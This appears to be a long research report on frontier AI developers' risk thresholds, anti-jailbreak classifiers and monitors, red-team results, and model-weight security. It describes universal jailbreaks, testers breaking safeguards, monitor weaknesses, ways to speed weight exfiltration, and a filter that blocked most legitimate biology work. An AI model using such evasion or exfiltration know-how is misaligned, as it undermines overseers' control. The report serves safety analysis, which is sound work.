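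Google's hacking alert remained in effect for Gemini 3 Pro, which solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in Google's original set, compared with four for Deep Think. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of the 13 challenges in a new set, and Google concluded that it was below the critical level. Google had reason to replace a test that its model had nearly completed, and solving a challenge is much easier than carrying out a major attack. But a company that keeps writing harder challenges can always produce some that its model fails, so the strength of Google's conclusion depends on how closely the new challenges match real attacks. Google has tried to establish that match by asking specialists to estimate the cost of each step in more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years.

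In April 2026 Google added two "tracked capability levels." A tracked level is a threshold, unlike an alert, and is set at "significant" rather than "severe" harm. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the other covers models with enough stealth and awareness of their own situation that Google could not rule out that they would undermine human control. Before releasing a model at a tracked level, Google has to assess the risk that remains after safeguards and find it acceptable, but it does not have to write a safety case. Google added no tracked level for hacking, where its models had been reaching the alert since 2025.

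*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the earlier trigger. It criticises Google for not explaining where significant harm ends and severe harm begins, and the framework for not specifying who can block a release.

In July 2026, Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, said that no model had reached a critical level and that Google would not launch one that did without appropriate mitigations, according to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons*. This position is firmer than the company's framework, which allows Google to accept a risk partly because rival models on the market are just as capable and less protected. Her statement does not cover the Gemini 4 models, which were released later.

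### Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons

Anthropic now separates help with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) from help with novel ones (CB-2). It treats its leading models as having CB-1 abilities, so the open question is whether they also have CB-2 abilities. The company sells its most capable model to everyone as Claude Fable, with strict safeguards, and to vetted organisations as Claude Mythos, with looser ones.

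In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, the first model in the line, only to selected users because of its hacking abilities. According to *Section 1* of an outside summary of its system card, Anthropic considered the risk from novel weapons low even if it released the model publicly, though with substantial uncertainty. Mythos Preview was the first model that Anthropic assessed under its February 2026 policy. According to *Section 2* of the same summary, that policy puts less weight on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk.

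With Mythos 5, Anthropic again decided that the model was below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It also added protections against the novel-weapons risk, although it had not found that the model crossed the threshold. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites this example to argue that developers make many of their real decisions in a grey area below the thresholds. The post proposes formal warning levels for that area, based on which obstacles to weapon-making a model removes.

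Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists the reworded CB-2 threshold among the revisions to its policy since February. The threshold now depends on whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepted this as a reasonable main scenario but worried that Anthropic would overlook other routes to a novel weapon.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 1 September, applies the new wording to Mythos 5.1 and again places the model below CB-2, with some uncertainty. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on that card, attributes the verdict to the model's mistakes, which were still frequent and hard to catch. Most of the experts who rated the model thought it could do most steps but left narrow gaps. Some considered it a knowledgeable specialist, but none considered it a world-leading expert.

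In a forum post, a group of outside reviewers examined the public evidence for 5.1 and agreed that the model was probably below CB-2. They were less satisfied with how Anthropic had reached that view, because the decision depended on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of them for chemical weapons. The reviewers could find no new automated test for CB-2 since late May.

The reviewers also suspected that one of the automated tests understated the model's ability. In a task on designing RNA sequences, human participants had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use and an allowance of one million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), worth about $50. Based on the salaries Anthropic pays such scientists, they estimated that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources. More computing power often improves a model's results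 on hard problems, so a larger allowance might have raised its score.

Their most serious complaint was that Anthropic had disclosed no outside testing of the model's chemical and biological abilities before release, although it had given outside testers early access for other risks. When a verdict depends on the private opinions of a few experts, the obvious way to check it is to give a second group access to the same material.

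Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November and again found that its model had not crossed a risk threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes results from an exercise in which 32 people used the model on two demanding scientific scenarios, one involving viruses that infect bacteria. Of these participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overrate the novelty of small variations on existing work.

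Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's judgment that the CB-2 threshold had not been reached, but wanted to know what score would have changed it. Anthropic had published such cut-offs for Opus 4 in 2025. Without them for CB-2, outsiders can see the results improving from model to model but can't tell how close the models are to the threshold.

### Automating AI research

The thresholds for AI research concern the developers' own work. A model that does the job of AI researchers could speed up the creation of more powerful models until the people overseeing them cannot keep up. The best evidence of such a speedup is the pace of a company's research, which outsiders can rarely observe. The three developers have defined the danger quite differently.

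| Developer and date | What counts as a crossing |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025, lower threshold | Fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic |
| Anthropic, 2025, higher threshold | One year's progress equal to two average years from 2018 to 2024 |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Substituting for its research scientists and engineers, or AI doubling the pace of progress |
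| OpenAI, 2025, High | Help equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
| Google, 2026, acceleration | AI progress accelerating substantially from historical rates because of AI |
| Google, 2026, automation | Fully automating any Google team that works on improving AI, at comparable cost |

In February 2026, Anthropic had difficulty ruling out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the lower of the company's 2025 thresholds. The model had reached the top of most automated tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. None thought that better tools could turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

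Later that month, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research as very low. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report in May and agreed with the conclusion but not with the argument for it. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. Later evidence persuaded it, including its own tests and the absence of any public report of Opus 4.6 automating a key field of research.

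METR thought the staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small and the questions were coarse, and METR had found in earlier research that people answer such questions inaccurately. It also pointed out that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes Anthropic's July 2026 definition of the acceleration threshold. A model crosses the threshold if Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The speed-up must also be plausibly due to AI doing research, rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

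The second condition had already mattered in April, when Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos Preview had improved faster than the earlier trend but attributed the gain to other causes. It held that view with less confidence than for any previous model. Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be well below its human engineers. After the redefinition, it reported that Claude Opus 5 was not close to substituting for its research staff and had not crossed the acceleration threshold either.

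In its August risk report, Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", although its best task-based tests no longer distinguished between models, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists. Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. It was less certain in the private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

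METR had access to the private version and calculated from one of Anthropic's main indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the threshold, which it described as an early warning.

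On the same day, METR published a broader study of Anthropic's research. Its main estimate, as summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), was that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Outsiders cannot check its reasoning on that point because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

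An estimate of 1.97, with a range from 1.3 to 3, leaves it unclear whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold set at two. In 2025, Anthropic treated Opus 4 as having crossed a threshold because its score in the weapons-planning trial was too close to the acceptable limit. By that standard, 1.97 would also have counted as a crossing.

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, believes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. She also estimated how much help researchers must be getting for overall progress to double. Progress comes from larger training runs and better methods, so if training runs keep growing at the old rate, methods must improve more than twice as fast to double the total rate. She allows for a factor of two to three. Better methods require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model that weights the two equally,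 the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so doubling or tripling that pace takes four to nine times as much labour. Because later discoveries are harder than earlier ones, Cotra's final estimate is about ten times as much labour, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about twelve.

Her model also shows that this kind of threshold is crossed late. If training runs and better methods each account for half of progress, AI could triple every researcher's effective labour while raising the overall pace by less than 40%. A company measuring only the overall pace would still be far below its threshold.

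In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, four days after METR's two publications, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and decided that the model had not triggered the threshold. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) credited the model with helping the company's engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. Mowshowitz accepted the CB-2 verdict on the same model but rejected the decision on this threshold outright.

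None of OpenAI's three threshold announcements up to September 2026 concerned AI research. As written, OpenAI's High level is easier to reach than Anthropic's threshold, because it is based on how much a model helps individual researchers, not on the overall pace of progress. If Anthropic's staff are even roughly right about how much faster they work, Anthropic's models would probably qualify as High. Such self-reports are weak evidence, as METR's criticism of the earlier survey showed, but a twelvefold speed-up is far more than an assistant for each researcher would provide.

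Google's acceleration level has a different weakness, because a model reaches it only after AI has already sped up progress substantially. Google can still get an early warning from its tests, and Gemini 3 Pro scored well below the alert threshold in November 2025. But such tests are becoming less useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

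### Do the thresholds recede?

Critics suspect that developers move a threshold whenever a model gets close to it. Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the company will rewrite the threshold or find some other way to ignore the crossing. He also expects companies to act when a model is obviously dangerous but hasn't technically crossed a threshold, and he thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good release decisions. But he objects that a commitment made in advance means little if the company keeps it only when it still agrees with it. He accepts that rules must sometimes loosen, but wants companies to have much stronger justification for changing them when a model is about to cross a threshold.

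Developers argue in their defence that the early definitions measured the wrong thing, which is largely convincing for AI research. "Entry-level researcher" was a vague standard, and by 2026 Anthropic applied it mainly by asking 16 colleagues. A model might also transform research without replacing any particular employee. The new definition includes a number, and METR was able to compare it with the company's data and reach an unwelcome conclusion. A company that only wanted to escape its threshold would probably not have chosen a new one that it was about to reach.

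However, the revision also changed the baseline for the doubling. Anthropic's higher threshold in 2025 required a doubling of the average pace of progress from 2018 to 2024, while the 2026 version requires a doubling of the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. The two versions measure progress somewhat differently, but doubling the fastest pace is generally harder than doubling the average.

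The charge is harder to dismiss in biology. Google changed its definition within two months of an alert that it had not yet resolved. Anthropic reworded CB-2 around the time it was finding the old question much harder to answer. Both companies had plausible reasons, since a model can know a great deal of biology without making an attack more likely. But each new wording relies on expert judgment at least as much as the old one, and neither company published a score that would count as crossing the new threshold.

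Developers could address much of the suspicion about revised definitions with little extra work by assessing the first model after a revision under both the old and new wording and publishing both results. If Gemini 3 Pro had triggered the old biology alert but not the new one, readers could have judged whether the new definition was better or just more lenient.

Mistakes about these biology thresholds are also easier to tolerate because Google and Anthropic kept strong safeguards on models they had judged to be below them. There is no similar protection against mistakes about automated AI research thresholds, because a filter on the public product does not slow a company's own researchers. The company also benefits for as long as it can say it has not reached the threshold.

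## Filters and monitoring against biological misuse

Filters on a public product are especially useful against biological misuse, because Anthropic and OpenAI were worried about novice customers getting help by questioning Claude or ChatGPT. Refusal training alone offered little protection, because in early 2025 almost anyone could look up a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get around its refusals, and use it on most models on the market. When the companies made their first biological designations, they added separate AI systems to check conversations, as well as procedures for catching and fixing whatever got through.

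### Why the companies concentrated on universal jailbreaks

The biosecurity specialists Anthropic consulted thought most of the danger lay in long processes with several difficult steps, during which a novice would need repeated advice. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) assumes dozens of questions over weeks or months. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion after working through the stages of an attack with outside experts. Neither company tried to keep every dangerous fact from its users. Anthropic's protections would often block single, commonly available pieces of information, such as the chemical formula of a nerve agent, but this was not their purpose.

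Such a novice needs a universal jailbreak, a single method that reliably defeats a model's safeguards across most questions in a dangerous field. Novices cannot tell good answers from bad ones, so a method that works on only some questions would leave them stuck. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a simplified process of *N* steps, in which the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, the rate their most successful tester achieved. The chance of getting detailed answers at every step is then 0.6 to the power of *N*, or about one in 165 for ten steps and one in 27,000 for twenty. These figures exaggerate the protection, because real steps are not independent or equally hard, and an attacker can rephrase a question or fill a gap from a textbook. Even so, blocking most answers can provide substantial protection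 when some get through.

The companies knew that this focus left gaps. Anthropic provisionally excluded attacks that do not involve weeks of contact with the model, though it admitted that someone might get a good plan quickly and carry it out alone. It claimed less protection against routes to a weapon that it had not studied. The CBRN-3 threshold covered four kinds of weapon, but the new classifiers on Opus 4 at first covered only biological ones. OpenAI concentrated on known biological threats but went beyond its High threshold by also trying to block experts who wanted help with them.

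### Anthropic's classifiers and repairs

Anthropic's system starts from a written list, which the company calls a constitution, of prohibited uses, clearly permitted uses, and uses that could be legitimate but might also help an attacker. A model without refusal training generates example questions and answers for each category, and software then translates, rephrases and disguises them to add variety. Anthropic trains its classifiers on the results. If the threat changes, staff can edit the list, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers. The permitted uses matter as much as the prohibited ones, because a classifier trained on too few harmless examples will block ordinary science.

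On Opus 4, one classifier checked the user's input and another checked the answer as the model wrote it, so the system could stop an answer partway through. Slower, more powerful classifiers examined conversations afterwards. This was too late to block an answer, but it could reveal jailbreaks that the fast classifiers had missed and how often they missed them.

Anthropic also offered a bug bounty of between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak of the system. At the top payment, a skilled tester who needed 50 hours would earn $520 an hour. Contractors watched public forums and black markets for unreported jailbreaks.

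Once Anthropic learns of a jailbreak, it can use a language model to write many variations on it for retraining the classifier. It tried this on about 16,000 prompts from earlier attack tests. Training on the older half cut the success rate of the newer half from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took less than an hour and evaluating it took one or two hours, though deploying it could take days. But retraining also raised the false positive rate (the share of harmless content that the classifier blocks) on a set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

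Organisations with a legitimate need could apply to Anthropic for exemptions from some of the filtering. Staff checked each applicant's legitimacy, security and record of following the rules, and the company could switch the filters back on if it saw signs of misuse.

### OpenAI's monitors and account bans

OpenAI sorted biological content into three categories: help with weapons, high-risk dual-use work and low-risk general science. The high-risk category covers any substantial help with designing, modifying, growing or deploying a self-replicating agent, so it includes some vaccine and drug research. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to refuse all requests for help with weapons and to avoid giving detailed, practical help on dual-use topics.

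Two monitors checked the user's messages, the agent's use of outside tools and its final answer in every conversation. A fast classifier picked out anything related to biology and passed it to a slower reasoning model, which categorized it and determined whether the user could see it.

OpenAI published each monitor's recall, the share of target content it catches, and precision, the share of its flags that are correct. The fast classifier had a recall of 96.0% and a precision of 73.7% on a sample resembling ordinary traffic. The reasoning monitor had a recall of 83.8% and a precision of 64.7% on deliberately difficult examples, including jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed. OpenAI had chosen to accept more false alarms to catch more dangerous content.

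The agent's training alone led it to respond safely to 87.9% of challenging prompts from testers with doctorates relevant to biosafety. If the agent and both monitors failed independently at the published rates, roughly 2% of such prompts would produce a dangerous answer that reached the user. A skilled attacker would probably succeed more often, by looking for prompts that defeat all the layers at once. The estimate is also uncertain because OpenAI measured the layers on different sets of prompts.

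OpenAI also used automated systems and human reviewers to find users seeking help with biological threats, including people who used several accounts. The company could ban them and, in extreme cases, report them to the police. When OpenAI ran two days of its testers' traffic through this process, every active tester was queued for human review, and staff banned them all. But someone who repeatedly attacks the filters for two days is much easier to spot than someone who spreads innocent-looking questions over months, and OpenAI's own analysis describes an attacker who takes months.

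### What happened when people attacked the safeguards

The best-known evidence for Anthropic's approach comes from tests of two systems. In the first test, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying. None got the model to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, too much to be usable as a product.

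The team then built a more permissive version aimed at chemical weapons and tested it with automated attacks. These succeeded 86% of the time against a model with only its refusal training, and less than 5% of the time once the classifiers were added. With the classifiers, the model refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations and needed 23.7% more computing power to run. These figures shouldn't be combined with the 3,000 hours, because people spent those hours attacking the unusable prototype, while the practical version was tested only with automated attacks.

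In a later public challenge, people broke a version of the classifiers. Of the 339 who got past them on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, four got past them on all eight. Each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50. Anthropic warned that the classifiers it deployed might be easier to break than those in the challenge, because they were smaller and it wanted them to raise fewer false alarms.

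Before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic tested its new classifiers on 10,000 disguised versions of 25 harmful biology questions, and the classifiers blocked 99.7% of them. The company's bounty program and other testing still found several ways to get past the classifiers, and Anthropic said it had effective fixes for these. Most of the answers obtained this way were much worse than an unprotected model's.

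Anthropic also tested whether a jailbreak would help a novice. It gave 24 people with scientific training but none in biology up to 16 hours to plan how to obtain a virus. Eight had only the internet, eight had an unprotected model, and eight had a protected model with an expert's jailbreak built into a tool. The group with the unprotected model did significantly better than the other two. The group with the jailbreak did about as well as the internet group, despite having an extra day because of technical problems. This supports the idea that defeating the classifiers can make a model less useful, but only eight people tested a single jailbreak, and Anthropic cautioned against assuming that other jailbreaks would have the same effect.

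*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a successor that uses less computing power and is apparently stronger. A very small detector screens every exchange using the model's internal calculations. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, which judges each answer together with the question that prompted it. The table compares this system with three earlier designs. A serious break is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight test questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. A universal break got answers to all eight.

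| System | Attack attempts | Serious breaks | Universal breaks | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Single classifier judging question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

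The savings are large and clear. The improvement in security is harder to establish, because the final system faced far fewer attempts, 198,000 over an estimated 1,736 hours. At the previous generation's rate, that many attempts would have produced only about one universal jailbreak, with roughly a one-in-three chance of none. The results also depend on who is attacking. Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak in the two-classifier system, but more expert testers outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

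Outside experts also broke early versions of OpenAI's safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing. OpenAI had given it information that an ordinary attacker would not have, including the monitors' reasoning and the text of the content policy. OpenAI fixed all seven weaknesses and planned to give the institute the updated system for more testing, but launched the product before the institute had tested that version. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, spent 40 hours testing the agent and found three partial weaknesses, which let attacks through some layers of the safeguards but not all. It considered the agent more resistant than comparable models, but warned that the safeguards relied so heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use that this monitoring could become a single point of failure.

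Sixteen biosafety experts working for OpenAI made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded the company's internal limits for biological risk. OpenAI either fixed the problem or decided on review that its policy allowed the content.

OpenAI tested whether ChatGPT agent helped novices with its safeguards in place, but published no such trial of what the agent could do without them. Participants without a biology background answered questions about making two known biological agents, once with only ordinary resources such as search engines and once with ChatGPT agent as well. With ChatGPT agent, average scores rose from 44.7% to 50.5% for one biological agent and fell from 37.8% to 36.9% for the other. OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect and could reasonably conclude that there wasn't one, but the study could have missed a smaller benefit.

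### What counted as sufficient

Anthropic acknowledged that its policy's requirement to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a model could reasonably be interpreted in several ways. It saw no sound basis for a numerical target, because nobody has real-world statistics on attacks carried out with AI. Instead, it asked whether it had identified the most likely routes to harm and put significant obstacles in the way. It rejected stricter readings that would have required it to block every route or stop every attempt, because it judged the burden to be out of proportion to the benefit.

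By 2025 Anthropic had to show only that attackers with realistic resources were "highly unlikely" to get seriously dangerous help consistently. This was a sensible engineering standard, but it was weaker than the 2023 promise that even world-class experts would fail to get such help. It allowed for occasional successes, which had already occurred in Anthropic's testing.

Anthropic forecast that a highly effective universal jailbreak would be publicly available on no more than one day in every five to ten, which was the closest it came to giving a number. Over a three-month project, that could mean 9 to 18 days of access. Anthropic thought this acceptable because a novice would need advice throughout the project and most jailbreaks make a model's answers worse. But a person can ask dozens of questions in a day. If a few good sessions are enough to produce a workable plan, the safeguards offer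 much less protection than Anthropic's main argument implies. Anthropic admitted that it could not say with confidence how likely this was.

OpenAI's argument has the same weak point. It stated that with the safeguards in place, "users cannot cause severe harm via the pathways described in our threat model", but later in the same document it acknowledged that someone might discover a new universal jailbreak after launch. It judged this risk small enough because such jailbreaks would be hard to find, users who tried might lose their accounts, and the company expected to fix any that became public. A jailbreak that its discoverer keeps secret is harder to deal with, because only the monitors and reviewers can catch it.

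Outside testers supplied evidence, but each company decided for itself whether the evidence was enough. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group made the finding from a confidential report, and the company published a summary of it. Anthropic published a redacted version of its own report and kept the details of its threat analysis private. Both companies had good reasons for secrecy, since a full account would help attackers, but outsiders therefore could not check whether the test questions matched the steps where a novice would most need help.

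In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Teran, a consultant at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, was broadly complimentary. She praised OpenAI for acting before it had definitive evidence of danger and for publishing so much of its testing. But she wanted to know how well the filters would resist jailbreaks, how OpenAI would vet researchers for special access, and how quickly it could detect and stop a real attacker. Tests before release can partly answer the question about jailbreaks. The answers to the other two depend on how OpenAI runs the system over months, so its launch document could contain little evidence about them.

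### Fable 5 and the cost to researchers

Anthropic was no longer certain that blocking a narrow set of weapons-related questions was enough when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It said this was because models had become better at practical scientific work and well-resourced attackers might want their help with dangerous research. The earlier reasoning about universal jailbreaks applies less well to such attackers. An expert can check the model's answers and may need help with only one or two hard steps, so even an unreliable jailbreak could be useful.

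Anthropic kept the older classifiers and added much broader ones. When these detected a request about biology or chemistry, Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answered instead of Fable 5, and the user received a notice. Most requests about either subject triggered the switch. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. In 2025, limits on data retention had restricted its slower monitoring.

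With these measures in place, Anthropic judged the catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons "low but still not negligible". It also rated the risk from novel weapons as low, but higher than for any earlier model and with significant uncertainty. Anthropic thought a determined and sophisticated state might well bypass the filters by stealing the model weights.

The same system card gives an idea of the help that the new block withheld from biologists. Anthropic paired six biologists who had doctorates with AI specialists and gave each pair 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease, using the model without the block. Two of the three pairs without a plant-disease specialist outscored all three pairs that had one. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Six pairs is a small sample, but the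 ability to let a generalist do a specialist's work makes the model both valuable to a laboratory and worrying in the hands of an attacker.

Anthropic reported that its new classifiers, including those for hacking, intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Averages like this don't show how often biologists are affected, because most people never ask about biology. Even the 0.05% refusal rate of the narrower 2026 system could be a serious nuisance to a small group. If one request in 200 concerned advanced biology and all the refusals were of those requests, the system would refuse 10% of them. The Opus 4 classifiers had blocked 72.3% of the questions or answers in the Virology Capabilities Test, whose questions resemble the problems that working virologists solve.

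The switch also complicated independent testing of Fable 5. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic's programming tool recorded changes of model in a separate log and not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to work out which model had produced each result. Developers who connected their own software to Fable 5 got a refusal instead of a switch unless they had arranged for another model to take over.

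Two months after the launch, Anthropic narrowed the block. Staff rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that these changes reduced biology-related switches by about 85% in the company's tests. People could now ask Fable 5 to explain laboratory results or symptoms, and doctors could get more help with clinical work. Anthropic said it had verified that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests, but gave no figure comparable to the 85%.

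Anthropic acknowledged that it had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked and had expected this to frustrate legitimate users. It said the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while it improved the filter. Blocking biology questions was reasonable as a temporary measure, because most users got the model sooner and biologists could still use the model Anthropic had previously sold as its best. The block becomes harder to defend the longer it lasts, because it most hurts people trying to develop treatments.

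The August change did little for them. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. A better classifier can only partly solve this, because a legitimate project and a dangerous one may involve the same work, and the text of a request may not reveal what the person intends to do. For example, researchers have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from studying toxic components of snake venom.

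Anthropic responded by starting a Life Sciences Verification Program, which vets professionals and gives those it approves access to its models with looser biology filters. The company had a commercial reason to make this work, since it was also selling tools to the same scientists. Turner's *Anthropic Expands Life Sciences Push With Claude Science* reports that it launched a research workbench for fields such as genomics and structural biology while preparing to restore worldwide access to Fable 5 after US export controls were lifted. Vetting is easiest for established institutions. Anthropic's 2025 exemptions went to organisations it already had a relationship with, and its first plans for biology access to Mythos 5 covered only a small number of researchers. An independent scientist or small laboratory without such connections may have an equally legitimate need but find it harder to prove.

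## Security for model weights and the late change to its standard

The filters on Claude and ChatGPT run only on services that the developers control, so they offer no protection once someone has stolen the weights. Anthropic pointed out that a thief would also have unlimited time to query the model. The company can repair its filters after a jailbreak but cannot take back a stolen copy. Its policy therefore required stronger security for storing any model that needed ASL-3 protections, even if the company did not plan to release it.

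### What the ASL-3 security standard covered

The standard required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic counted its own employees among these attackers, along with criminal gangs, corporate espionage teams and state programmes that attack many targets at once with known methods. It excluded state programmes aimed specifically at the company and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. It reasoned that a model at this level would not add much to what such groups could already do.

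A 2024 RAND report, which Anthropic's policy cites as guidance, defines five levels of security. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 should stop professionals looking for easy targets. Level 3 should stop organised crime and insiders. Level 4 should stop routine operations by the most capable states, and level 5 should stop those states' top-priority operations. RAND thought level 5 was not yet achievable and would probably need help from national security agencies. ASL-3 aimed for roughly level 3 against outsiders. The dispute was later about how far it protected against insiders.

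Anthropic said it had added more than 100 security controls for ASL-3, and described a few of them:

- **Two-person authorisation.** An employee who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically. An attacker who has taken over one account therefore still needs someone else to agree.
- **Software allowlisting.** Company devices run only approved programs. Anthropic said this blocks less sophisticated malware, the sort an employee might install by opening an infected file.
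- **Code review.** Changes to sensitive code need extra reviews and a cryptographic signature showing who made them. Claude helps to review the routine changes.
- **Limits on outbound data.** Anthropic restricts how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. It called this control experimental and its first version "preliminary".

The standard also included an expectation that 5–10% of employees would work on security. Anthropic reported 5.2%. A year earlier it had put the share at around 8% and expected it to grow. The company was expanding quickly, so a smaller share could still mean more security staff. Anthropic also may not have counted the same jobs both times.

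Other parts of the standard were easier to satisfy than they sound. Anthropic had to plan for independent audits but did not have to complete one before activating ASL-3. Outside auditors had reviewed an early design of the controls and suggested important improvements. The company's list of remaining work included "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls", so some systems or staff were evidently still exempt from some controls.

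### How a limit on outbound data slows a theft

The weights of a leading model make a very large file, which helps protect them because a larger file takes longer to copy. The time needed is the file's size divided by the rate at which data can leave. Anthropic published neither figure, so the numbers below are only an illustration. They are based on a model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each, or one terabyte in total.

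| Limit on outbound data | Time to copy one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |

Suppose the security team needs two days to notice unusual traffic and cut it off. At 100 megabits per second, a thief would have finished copying the weights a day earlier. At 10 megabits per second, the thief would have about a fifth of the file, which is not a working model. The limit only gives the defenders more time, so it is useful only together with monitoring.

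A thief could shorten the transfer in several ways. Storing each parameter less precisely might halve the file size, and therefore the time, but would make the model somewhat worse. If the limit applies to each machine separately, ten compromised machines can send the file ten times as fast as one. A single limit on all traffic would have to leave room for the answers sent to customers. A service that sends 4 megabytes of text a second sends a terabyte about every three days, so the limit could not go below that rate without interrupting the product. A thief who could disguise the weights as 1% of that text would still need more than nine months to send a terabyte.

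Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough, over time, that an attacker deep inside its systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights unnoticed. It did not say that they were that low in May 2025. Anthropic said that working on the limits had already forced it to find out how data was leaving its systems, and that it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

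### What OpenAI disclosed about its High security

OpenAI's framework also required stronger security for a High model. When the company applied the High designation to ChatGPT agent in July 2025, the agent's system card described the biological safeguards at length and covered security in one general paragraph. OpenAI wrote that it had put in place the safeguards associated with a High model, but did not say clearly whether these included the framework's security controls.

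They should have under the framework's own terms. But the High security standard is vague, and OpenAI published few details of how it had applied the standard. Outside critics therefore could not establish exactly what the company was claiming, and had almost no way to show that it had fallen short.

Anthropic disclosed much more, including the kinds of attacker it had excluded, but its list of controls does not show how well they work. The company held several standard security certifications, but these cover general practice and do not test whether a criminal gang could steal Claude's weights. An independent auditor could have examined the confidential details and published only whether the standard was met, but neither company offered such an audit.

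### The amendment of 14 May

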